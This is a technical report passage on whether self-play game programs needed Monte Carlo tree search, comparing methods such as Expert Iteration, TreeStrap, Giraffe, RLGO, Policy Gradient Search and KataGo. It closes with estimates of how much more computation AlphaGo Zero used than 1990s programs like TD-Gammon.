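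The experiment began with a plain MCTS that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board. Two versions of a convolutional network were then trained on 100,000 of its decisions, one to predict the move the search chose and the other to predict the share of visits each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the version trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training penalized it only slightly for confusing two moves with almost equal visits, which put more weight on positions where the choice matters.

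After another 300,000 decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, without doing any search. Anthony and colleagues then let the search use the network's suggestions, and it beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but this hardly mattered, because the plain search scored only 56% against the original version when given twice as many simulations.

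For the main comparison, Anthony and colleagues continued training this network with either Expert Iteration or the policy-gradient method that the first AlphaGo had used to improve its imitation network. Both used the same network design. They measured progress against the number of times the program evaluated the network, which accounts for the computation used in search. Over five runs of each method, Expert Iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily. They think search prevents the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move.

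The final program also learned a value function. It won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-written theorem-proving routines, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 1.0 was not the best Hex program, since the newer MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo points stronger on a slightly larger board. But the result shows that search inside the training loop was useful with far less computation than DeepMind used. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

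### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Search also improves play after training. Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo Zero version from the 40-day run at 5,185 Elo points with search, at five seconds per move. The raw network, which plays the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would score about 5 points in a million games against the version with search. But a gap this wide has to be estimated through matches with programs of intermediate strength, so the exact number means little.

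Although weaker than the full program, the single raw network was almost as strong without lookahead as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the first program to beat a professional. That version had a rating of 3,144 on the same scale, and its search ran on 176 graphics processors. The raw network had learned much of what AlphaGo Zero's searches discovered during training.

So the 2,130 points measure only what search adds to a finished network, not how good the network would have been if it had trained without search. The Hex experiment is better evidence of what search adds during training, because both methods started from the same point and differed only in how they trained.

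### When search fails to improve the policy

DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves largely by trial and error. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, later showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The visit shares come close to the policy $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k+N}$$

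where $N$ is the number of simulations and $k$ the number of legal moves. The first sum is the expected result of $y$ according to the search. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities $P$, known as a *regularisation* term. Many learning methods without search use a similar penalty, because a policy that changes too much on the basis of uncertain values can easily get worse.

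The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on. With three moves and $c = 1$, it falls from 0.24 after 10 simulations to 0.03 after 1,000. A short search therefore stays close to the network's policy, while a long one relies mostly on the values found during the search.

The problem also has an exact solution:

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example $\alpha$ is about 0.40, and moves A, B and C get 24%, 70% and 6%, compared with 30%, 70% and 0% from the visit counts. The exact solution never gives a move zero probability, because the penalty would then be infinite.

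Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with this solution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped greatly with 5 simulations per move and only slightly with 50. With 5 simulations, most of the benefit came from giving the network a better training target.

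Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, worked out when a search can make the policy worse. They define policy improvement by a simple condition: the move chosen after the search must have an expected value at least as high as a move drawn from the network's own probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[Q(a_{\text{chosen}})] \;\ge\; \sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)$$

In their counterexample, three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. The network alone has an expected result of 0.2, because it plays the winning move a fifth of the time. If the program looks only at the two most probable moves and picks the better one, it never plays the winning move, and the expected result drops to 0. Without noise, AlphaZero's rule also uses its first two simulations on those two moves. It would reach the winning move at the fourth simulation, so the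 failure comes from stopping too early.

The noise in AlphaZero's search makes such failures less likely but does not rule them out, and it can make a policy worse that was already perfect. Danihelka and colleagues replaced it with a different kind of randomness:

1. The program adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability.
2. It searches only the moves with the highest totals. The single highest one is distributed exactly like a move drawn from the network's probabilities.
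3. It adds a term that increases with each move's value in the search, and plays the move with the highest new total.

The guarantee follows from the last two steps. The move that the network would have sampled is always among those searched, and the added term can replace it only with a move of equal or higher value. In the counterexample, a search of two moves now includes the winning one 49% of the time. If the program gives the values enough weight to play the winning move whenever the search includes it, the expected result rises from 0.2 to 0.49. The proof assumes that the search values are correct, much as Galperin needed a value function without systematic flaws in 1994.

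Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. They assign the network's average value to any move the search has not visited, so the network does not learn to reject a move merely because the search did not have time to try it.

On 9×9 Go, the original version of MuZero failed to learn when it used 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, while the repaired version learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations per move in the test games. With 400 simulations per move, the repaired search did at least as well as the original on the full Go board and in chess. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,600 simulations per move in training, far more than the numbers with which the original MuZero failed to learn.

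## Can self-play learning succeed without Monte Carlo tree search?

The experiments in Hex showed that search inside the training loop beats a plain policy gradient, but they tested only one kind of search. Other researchers kept more of the 1990s approach than DeepMind did. They retained parts such as TD learning, a linear evaluation function or alpha-beta search and changed the rest, so their programs are partial reruns of the older experiments.

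### TreeStrap: learning from the whole search

The closest repeat of the KnightCap experiment is Meep, a chess program that Veness, Silver and colleagues trained through self-play in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (2009). Meep also used alpha-beta search and a linear evaluation function, with 1,812 handcrafted features, but unlike KnightCap it started with small random numbers for all its weights, including the piece values.

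The main change was in the training targets. TD-Gammon moved the value of a position towards the value of the next position in the game. KnightCap's TDLeaf compared a search before a move with a search after it. Either way, the target depends on moves that the players really made, so it is only as good as those moves. Meep's method, TreeStrap, takes its targets from a single search of the current position $x_t$. It moves the evaluation of every position $s$ inside the search tree towards the value that the search found for $s$:

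$$V(s) \leftarrow V_{\text{search from } x_t}(s) \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ in the tree}$$

Suppose the program can play move A or move B. Its evaluation function rates the current position at +1.0 pawns, the position after A at +2.0 and the position after B at 0. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions rated +3.0 and −2.0, and two replies to B, rated +1.0 and +0.5. A two-ply minimax search assumes that the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so it values A at −2.0, B at +0.5 and the current position at +0.5.

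| Position | Current rating | TD target ($\lambda = 0$) | TreeStrap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| After A | +2.0 | −2.0, or +3.0 if the opponent blunders | −2.0 |
| After B | 0 | none | +0.5 |

A program that looks one ply ahead plays A, and TD learning then raises the value of the current position, which should go down. A larger $\lambda$ would pass back part of the later correction, but also the effects of any blunder. TD learning gets no information about B, which the program didn't play. TreeStrap corrects all three ratings before either side moves.

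Alpha-beta search complicates this because it skips replies that can't affect the choice of move. If it has already valued B at +0.5 and then finds the −2.0 reply to A, it stops looking at A. It knows only that A is worth at most −2.0. TreeStrap therefore works with an upper bound $a(s)$ and a lower bound $b(s)$, and corrects a rating only if it lies outside them:

$$\delta(s) = \begin{cases} a(s) - V(s) & \text{if } V(s) > a(s) \\ b(s) - V(s) & \text{if } V(s) < b(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

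The program would lower its rating of +2.0 for A but would not change a rating of −3.0. It can read the bounds from the hash table of searched positions that chess programs already keep.

The aim is to train the evaluation function to predict the result of a search. If the function learned to match a search of depth $D$ perfectly, a search of depth $k$ with the new function would be as good as a search of depth $k + D$ with the old one. The first NNUE networks for Stockfish later learned from search results in much the same way.

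Veness and colleagues trained versions of Meep with several methods, always from random weights and through self-play, with the same features and the same time per game. About 16,000 games between these versions produced the following ratings, which are not comparable with human ones:

| Training method | Positions corrected after each search | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 250 |
| TDLeaf | One, at the tip of the best line | 1068 |
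| RootStrap | The current position only | 1362 |
| TreeStrap with full minimax | All inside the tree | 1807 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | All inside the tree | 2157 |

TreeStrap with alpha-beta finished almost 1,100 points above TDLeaf. Both methods had the same thinking time, so faster hardware cannot explain the difference. RootStrap also takes its target from the current search, but it was only about 300 points better than TDLeaf, so most of the gain came from learning from the whole tree. Learning from the whole tree gives the program far more training data, and it trains the evaluation function on positions that arise in a search when one side makes moves that no sensible player would make in a game.

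The TDLeaf result also helps to explain KnightCap's failure at self-play, which could easily be blamed on its repetitive games. Variety alone was not enough to make TDLeaf work from random weights, since Meep varied its games with a small opening book and still only reached the level of a weak amateur with TDLeaf.

Veness and colleagues then entered Meep in fast games on the Internet Chess Club, mostly against people. With weights learned from self-play, its rating ranged from 1950 to 2197, which they describe as weak master level. With weights learned from playing Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, its rating was about 150 points higher. Good opponents still helped, but less than they had helped KnightCap.

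Meep also scored 13.5 points in 15 games against International Masters, the title below grandmaster. Silver and colleagues later attributed this result to self-play, but the original paper does not specify whether Meep used the weights learned from self-play or the better weights learned from games against Shredder. Very fast games also favour computers, which rarely overlook simple tactics.

The chess program Meep learned to play at master level from random weights, without Monte Carlo tree search or a neural network. Its learning algorithm, TreeStrap, found good weights within about 1,000 games of five minutes each, or three and a half days of play. The improvement over TDLeaf therefore came from a change of method that was compatible with the alpha-beta programs of the 1990s.

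### Neural networks with minimax search

TDLeaf did better when experts supplied some of the piece values. Veness and colleagues mention that Chinook, the world champion checkers program, used TDLeaf to learn an evaluation function that compared favourably with the one its developers had tuned by hand. Chinook's values for ordinary checkers and kings were fixed at expert settings, and KnightCap's piece values had also started at expert settings.

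Lai's (2015) master's thesis, *Giraffe*, combined TDLeaf with deep neural networks. The program learned chess through self-play with little handcrafted knowledge, although its inputs included maps of which pieces attacked and defended each square. Lai found that its evaluation function was about as good as those of the best chess programs, which contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

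Giraffe also searched differently from an ordinary minimax program, which follows each line to roughly the same depth. It used a second network to estimate how likely each move was to be the best, and stopped following a line once it became too improbable. The network ranked the best move among its top three, out of about 35 legal moves, 70% of the time. It served the same purpose as the policy network that AlphaGo made famous a few months later, but Giraffe still used minimax to combine the values at the tips of the tree.

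The complete Giraffe program played at about the level of an International Master, far above NeuroChess but well below the best programs of 2015. Its result shows that TD learning, a neural network and minimax search could together produce strong chess. Giraffe had a deeper network, a new search and access to a university's computing cluster, so how much each contributed is unclear.

Quentin Cohen-Solal's Descent, from 2020, is a more direct alternative to AlphaZero that trains a deep network through self-play with minimax search instead of MCTS. Like TD-Gammon, it learns a value function but no policy, and like TreeStrap, it learns from positions throughout the search tree. The search extends promising lines to the end of the game, so the tree includes real game results. Athenan, which is based on Descent, has won gold medals in many games at the Computer Olympiad. Most of those games attract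 much less competition than chess or Go, so the medals are better evidence that the method is general than that it matches AlphaZero in the hardest cases.

### Averaging and minimax

Silver and colleagues gave a reason AlphaZero might need MCTS. A deep network can represent more than a linear function, but it may also make odd mistakes in particular positions. MCTS averages the network's estimates over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. Minimax picks the highest or lowest estimate at each step, so it passes the largest errors up to the current position.

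Suppose, for example, that 100 positions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 100 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the highest estimate will be about 0.25 on average. A player that chooses the position with the highest estimate will therefore appear to have a clear advantage when it has none.

Real errors are not independent, however. Positions in the same part of a search tree look alike, so a network that misjudges one will often misjudge the others in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove the shared error. Averaging also reacts slowly when a single reply refutes a move, because the search must visit that reply many times before the average falls far enough. This may be one reason why chess programs that used MCTS without a strong network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

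Veness and colleagues, including David Silver, had described almost the same problem in 2009. They noted that a program may misjudge positions that are rare in games but common in searches, and that these wrong values tend to spread up the search tree. Their algorithm, TreeStrap, trains on those positions. Minimax is good at finding the evaluation function's worst errors, and TreeStrap can correct them whenever a deeper search exposes them.

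The minimax programs show that evaluation errors do not rule out strong play. Meep is weak evidence because its evaluation function was linear and the argument concerns neural networks. Giraffe is better evidence, and so is DeepChess, which learned from human games and, according to Silver and colleagues, reached a strong grandmaster level with a deep network and alpha-beta search. The clearest counterexample came after AlphaZero, when Stockfish combined a neural network evaluation (NNUE) with alpha-beta search.

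Silver and colleagues had some evidence for MCTS. In their first tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which contradicted a common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. But the two programs also had different evaluation functions and hardware, so a cleaner test would give the same network to both kinds of search.

Network speed probably explains AlphaZero's use of MCTS better than evaluation error does. AlphaZero's network was too slow for a conventional deep alpha-beta search, but MCTS could focus its fewer evaluations on the moves to which the policy gave high probability. NNUE networks are fast enough for alpha-beta.

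### Temporal-difference search in Go

A program can also search without storing a tree. In *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012) began with RLGO, a program close to those of the 1990s. RLGO learned 9×9 Go by TD learning from self-play. Its linear value function had about a million inputs, each representing a particular pattern of stones in an area of up to 3×3 points. The rules for making these patterns contained no knowledge of Go beyond the grid of the board.

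RLGO trained for a million games, more than any of the Go programs of the 1990s. It reached a rating of about 1200, on a scale where GNU Go is rated 1800, and by then it was improving only slowly. So even with that many games, TD learning did not produce a strong program when the value function used only small patterns. This result doesn't show what a large network would have learned from the same number of games.

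Silver and colleagues then applied the same learning rule during play. Before each move, RLGO played simulated games against itself from the current position and adjusted its weights after every simulated move. The weights could therefore adapt to patterns that were bad in general but good in the current game. With 10,000 simulated games per move, RLGO's rating rose by about 500 points, to almost 1700. After about six moves of the real game, the adjusted weights were no better than the general ones, so the program had to keep relearning.

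In its strongest settings, RLGO switched to a handcrafted policy from another Go program after the first six moves of each simulated game, which added about 300 points. Silver and colleagues compared it with a plain version of MCTS that used the same policy. With equal numbers of simulations, RLGO was at least as good on the 9×9 board and about 500 points better on a 15×15 board. It took three to four times as long per simulation, so on large boards the two were about equal for the same computing time. On a 5×5 board, plain MCTS was much better because it could search the game almost completely.

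RLGO's advantage on large boards comes from sharing information between positions. Plain MCTS stores a separate average for each position, and on a large board it visits most positions only once or twice. Each of RLGO's weights applies to every position that contains its pattern, so one simulated game can improve many estimates.

The best version of Silver and colleagues' program started from weights learned in advance, adapted them before each move and then added an alpha-beta search. It reached a rating of 2130 on a server for Go programs. A later version of NeuroGo, the strongest of the earlier self-taught programs in this report, was rated at about 1850. The best MCTS programs, which used much more knowledge of Go, were rated above 2600. TD learning had become competitive with basic MCTS, but only after Silver and colleagues turned it into a form of search.

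### Policy Gradient Search in Hex

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, tried something similar with deep networks. They kept the training loop of Expert Iteration, in which a network learns from the results of search, and replaced the tree. At the start of each game, the program makes a temporary copy of its policy network. Before each move, it uses this copy to play out lines from the current position. When a line reaches a new position $s_L$, the value network estimates the result, and the program adjusts the temporary policy's weights $\theta$:

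$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,V(s_L)\sum_{i=1}^{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is AlphaGo's policy-gradient rule, with an estimated value in place of the final result. Moves from promising lines of play become more likely in the next simulation. The program changes only the last part of the network, so each update takes less than a hundredth of the computation.

Anthony and colleagues compared this method with MCTS and with simple rollouts, in which the policy stays fixed during the search. They cite Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon work of 1996 as the source of the simple version. Each method ran 800 simulations per move with the same six networks. Averaged over these networks, the gains over the raw network were:

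| Search method | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Rollouts with a fixed policy | 204 |
| Policy Gradient Search | 269 |
| MCTS | 292 |

Simple rollouts therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of MCTS. Like the shortened rollouts in the 1996 backgammon study, they stopped each line of play early and used a network to estimate the result. The replies improved during the search in the other two methods, but not in simple rollouts.

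The differences grew when Anthony and colleagues used each method in training, where each round starts from the results of the last. After about two million games of 9×9 Hex, MCTS had produced the strongest networks and simple rollouts the weakest. The program trained with Policy Gradient Search won 58% of its games against MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program at the time, while the one trained with simple rollouts won 17%. Both had started from random weights and were still improving.

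The rollout result is close to a test of Tesauro and Galperin's proposal to train a network on rollouts. The idea worked with a modern network and a game without dice, since a program that wins 17% of its games against MoHex 2.0 is already a strong player. Using a better search improved the results considerably.

### Self-play without search in training

Some of the best recent results come from games with hidden information. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which. Because a player doesn't know the exact position, an ordinary search tree has no single starting point. A good player also has to bluff, so the best move depends on what the player would have done with other pieces.

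*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned through self-play without search. It reached the top three on the online Stratego platform Gravon. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player, and expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship.

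Ataraxos, which also trained through self-play without a search tree, went much further. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, it played 20 games against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. That is a score of 85%, or a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Sokota and colleagues, who developed Ataraxos, report that training cost a few thousand dollars. A program trained without a tree can still search when it plays, so the match is evidence about training, not about play without lookahead.

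In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an even simpler method for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They trained a transformer for seven days on four graphics processors, using a plain policy gradient and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The program then beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

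These successes don't show that self-play would succeed in chess or Go without search. Hidden information, like the dice in backgammon, makes it hard for people to calculate far ahead, so a program with good judgement loses less by not searching. Strong players of games with hidden information must also vary their moves to stay unpredictable, which may give self-play some of the variety that dice provide.

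### What was necessary

For chess, Go and Hex, the evidence points to search of some kind, but not to MCTS in particular:

| Program | Kept from the 1990s | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meep | Linear function, handcrafted features, alpha-beta search | Learned from every position in the search tree | Weak master at chess |
| Giraffe | TDLeaf, minimax search | Deep networks for values and moves | International Master at chess |
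| RLGO | TD learning, linear function | Learned again from the current position before each move | Above earlier self-taught programs at 9×9 Go, below the best MCTS programs |
| Policy Gradient Search | Rollouts | Deep network, policy that adapts during the search | 58% against MoHex 2.0 at 9×9 Hex |
| Generals.io program | Self-play without search | Transformer, policy gradient | Beat the two strongest human players |

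RLGO, the best example of play without search, won 5% of its games against a weakened GNU Go when it relied only on what it had learned in advance. It won more than half when it simulated 5,000 games per move with no prior learning. In Hex, better search during training led to stronger networks, and MCTS outperformed both alternatives.

MCTS therefore has an advantage in some games, and none of the minimax programs that learned from random weights in these experiments came near AlphaZero's strength in chess or Go. But their results don't establish how strong such programs could become, because Meep used a linear evaluation function and trained for days on ordinary hardware, and Giraffe was a student project. Stockfish plays chess at the highest level using alpha-beta search with a neural network, and alpha-beta search gave Meep good training targets from a random start.

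For chess, then, the lack of MCTS does not explain why the self-taught programs of the 1990s stayed weak. They already had a suitable search method but learned from only one position per search. Go was harder because alpha-beta search gave programs much less to learn from. Go programmers needed a new kind of search, a much better value function, or both.

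## How much more computing did AlphaZero use, and could the 1990s have afforded it?

In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played about three times as many training games as TD-Gammon 2.1, but used roughly 27 million times as much computation per move. One of its games took about 70 times as much computation as all 1.5 million of TD-Gammon's games combined. No computer of the 1990s could have finished such a run in a human lifetime. But TD-Gammon used only a small part of the computing power that existed at the time, and later programs have learned some games well with far less computation than DeepMind used.

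### Counting the operations

In AlphaGo Zero, and to a lesser extent in TD-Gammon, most of the work of self-play goes into choosing moves. A reasonable estimate of the total is therefore

$$\text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{evaluations per move} \times \text{operations per evaluation}$$

An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. A network multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a sum, so each use of a weight takes two operations.

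TD-Gammon evaluated each legal move once, so it needed about 20 evaluations to choose a move. I assume its network had 300 inputs, about 200 for the raw board and the rest for handcrafted features. Its 80 hidden units would then have had about 24,000 weights, and one evaluation would have taken about 48,000 operations, two per weight.

AlphaGo Zero's 8 billion multiplications per position come to 16 billion operations, counting an addition with each multiplication. Silver and colleagues do not give the average length of its games, but the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes 211 moves.

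| | TD-Gammon 2.1 | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1.5 million | 4.9 million | 3.3 |
| Moves per game | 55 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Evaluations per move | 20 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Operations per evaluation | 48,000 | 16 billion | 340,000 |
| Total operations | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 340 million |

The larger network accounts for far more of the increase in computing than the search does. It had about 950 times as many weights as TD-Gammon's and used nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points.

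The count leaves out some smaller amounts of computing. AlphaGo Zero learned from 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computing as evaluating it, so this adds only 0.3% to the total. The program also played 400 games to test a new version of the network after every 1,000 batches, and these 280,000 games add another 6%. For TD-Gammon, which adjusted its weights after every move, learning may have increased the total by half.

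Other simplifications make the AlphaGo Zero figure too high. The program resigned most games that were clearly lost, and it kept the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next, so it did not always need 1,600 new evaluations. The ratio of 340 million could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that would not affect any of the conclusions below.

### Checking against other estimates

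OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. It estimates AlexNet's training at 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so AlphaGo Zero's training took about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

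OpenAI's figure is more than five times the estimate for the three-day run. For the 40-day run, which used 29 million games and a deeper network, the same formula gives $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about twice OpenAI's figure. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, so the two estimates agree if OpenAI meant the longer run.

The blog post on AlphaGo Zero's cost bases its estimate on the hardware instead. At 0.4 seconds per move, playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves would take 1,595 machines three days. The post assumes each machine has four of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), for a total of 6,380 chips, which would cost about $3 million to rent at 2018 prices.

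That estimate is probably too high, judging by the figures Silver and colleagues later published for AlphaZero. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 chips, and in Go it played 21 million games in 34 hours at 0.2 seconds per move. That works out to an average of 146 moves per game if each game used one chip, but only 36 if each used four, which is impossibly short for Go. The chess figures also fit one chip per game, giving an average of 92 moves, counting both sides. If AlphaGo Zero also used one chip per game, its three-day run would have needed about 1,600 chips and cost around $750,000.

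The formula gives about $10^{22}$ operations for AlphaZero's chess run, more than 100 million times TD-Gammon's total. Chess took less computing than Go because the network covers 64 squares instead of 361 points. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of the nine hours of training, so training could have stopped much earlier and still produced a superhuman player.

### AlphaGo Zero on a 1990s supercomputer

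The 32 IBM supercomputer nodes that Tesauro and Galperin used for their backgammon rollouts could each do about 100 million operations per second at full speed, or 3.2 billion together. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have taken them

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{22}}{3.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 270{,}000 \text{ years}$$

If resignations and reused searches halved the work, the time would fall to about 130,000 years. But real programs rarely reach a machine's full speed, and at a third of that speed, without those savings, the run would take 800,000 years. ASCI Red, the fastest computer in the world in the late 1990s at about a trillion operations per second, would still have needed about 850 years.

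In a full year, the 32 nodes could do about $10^{17}$ operations. That would have paid for 18 of AlphaGo Zero's training games.

TD-Gammon's training was small even compared with the computing IBM had. At full speed, the 32 nodes could have done it in about seven hours. To measure how well one program played with rollouts, Tesauro and Galperin ran 5,000 games, which took about 350 hours on 32 nodes. That is up to $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, 50 times as many as TD-Gammon 2.1 needed for its entire training.

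Schraudolph and colleagues' plain Go network, with about 3,300 weights, needed even less computing. Its 659,000 training games took around $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations, assuming 80 moves per game and an average of 50 legal moves per turn. The self-play experiments of the 1990s therefore used thousands of times less computing than a well-funded laboratory could have done in a year, although most researchers didn't have access to a machine that powerful.

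General improvements in hardware explain only part of the 340-million-fold increase. OpenAI found that the computation behind well-known AI results doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. At that pace, the computation used in training would have grown about 2,000-fold between the mid-1990s and 2017. The rest of the increase came from specialised chips, the use of thousands of them at once, and DeepMind's willingness to pay for them.

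### KataGo: the same strength for much less

DeepMind wanted to find out how strong its method could become and had little reason to economise on computing. In 2019 David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, showed how much of the computation was unnecessary. His paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes KataGo, a Go program that follows AlphaZero's method, starting from random play and using no human games.

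Wu compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors of the same type, or 1.4 processor-years. In three 400-game matches against ELF under different conditions, KataGo scored 60% to 64%. It was also about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a replication that volunteers had trained over several years.

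To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed each time:

| Technique | What it does | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 65% |
| Global pooling | Some layers use averages and maxima over the whole board | 60% |
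| Go-specific features | The input marks ladders and strings with few free neighbouring points, for example | 55% |
| Varying the search | Only a quarter of moves get a full search | 37% |
| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 30% |
| Forced exploration | The search gives unlikely moves a minimum number of tries, then removes the wasted ones from the training target | 25% |

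AlphaZero's policy needs long searches for training, because a short search hardly improves on the network's own suggestions. But long searches limit how many games can be played, and the value function needs many games because each supplies only one result. KataGo solved this conflict by varying the length of the search. It played most moves after a quick search of 100 to 200 simulations, which reduced the computing needed per game. It ran 600 to 1,000 simulations on the remaining quarter of moves, and the network trained only on the positions given the longer search.

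The most valuable technique has a precedent in Schraudolph and colleagues' structured network, which also learned from the fate of every point. Wu explains that if a program loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of who owns each point shows where the mistake was, which the final result alone does not.

The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9. The four techniques that would work in other games contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go contribute 2.6. Wu thinks 9 is an underestimate, because several techniques helped more as training went on. KataGo also saved computation by starting with a small network and enlarging it in three steps. The first network needed about a 24th as much work per position as the final one. Some of the remaining difference from ELF probably comes from implementation details.

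Implementation details can matter as much as new ideas. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier one-week run of KataGo had major bugs. After Wu fixed them and made some minor optimisations, a new run reached the same strength in just over three days on slightly less hardware.

### Repeating the calculation with KataGo

KataGo's processors could each do up to 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. If training used a third of that speed, as OpenAI usually assumes for graphics processors, KataGo's 1.4 processor-years amount to about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The 32 nodes of 1996 would have needed 18,000 years to do that many, and ASCI Red nearly 60.

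KataGo used about 50 times less computation than ELF and about 15 times less than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. That was enough to beat ELF, which was already superhuman. Wu mentions that several people had used KataGo's code to train networks from scratch on a single graphics processor and reached the level of strong or top human amateurs within days. Three days on a processor like KataGo's come to about $10^{19}$ operations, which would take a century on the 32 nodes but about four months on ASCI Red.

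ASCI Red, the fastest computer of the late 1990s, might have been able to train a Go program to strong amateur level if someone had known in advance exactly what to run. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the machine would have run at full speed and leaves out the experiments needed to find a good method.

KataGo needed less computing to reach the old level, but its training continued past that point. By 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its latest networks had used more than 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times as much as the 2019 run, and were much stronger.

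### Small boards

1990s computers could have run AlphaZero's method on smaller games. If Anthony and colleagues' factor of 100,000 refers to AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, their Expert Iteration program for 9×9 Hex used about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which would have taken the 32 nodes about three years.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, and each program searched only 64 positions per move. The conventional program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short. On the 9×9 board, the fastest run reached almost perfect play in a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

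For each board size, Jones recorded the best rating that any network had achieved with a given amount of training computation. Between random and perfect play, these ratings lie close to

$$\text{Elo} = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $n$ is the width of the board and a rating of 0 means perfect play. Ten times as much computation adds about 500 points, and each increase in board width multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

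For perfect play on a 9×9 board, the formula gives $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, while Jones capped the largest runs at $10^{17}$. The 32 nodes could have done the smaller amount in about two months and the larger in about a year. On an 8×8 board, the formula gives $2.4 \times 10^{15}$, less than Tesauro and Galperin spent on their 350-hour test.

| Task | Operations | Time on 32 nodes at full speed |
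|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1, training | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 7 hours |
| Perfect 8×8 Hex (Jones) | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 9 days |
| Test of rollouts (Tesauro and Galperin) | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 350 hours |
| Perfect 9×9 Hex (Jones) | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | 2 months to 1 year |
| Expert Iteration, 9×9 Hex | $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 3 years |
| KataGo, strong amateur at Go | $10^{19}$ | 100 years |
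| KataGo, main run of 2019 | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 18,000 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | $10^{22}$ | 90,000 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 270,000 years |

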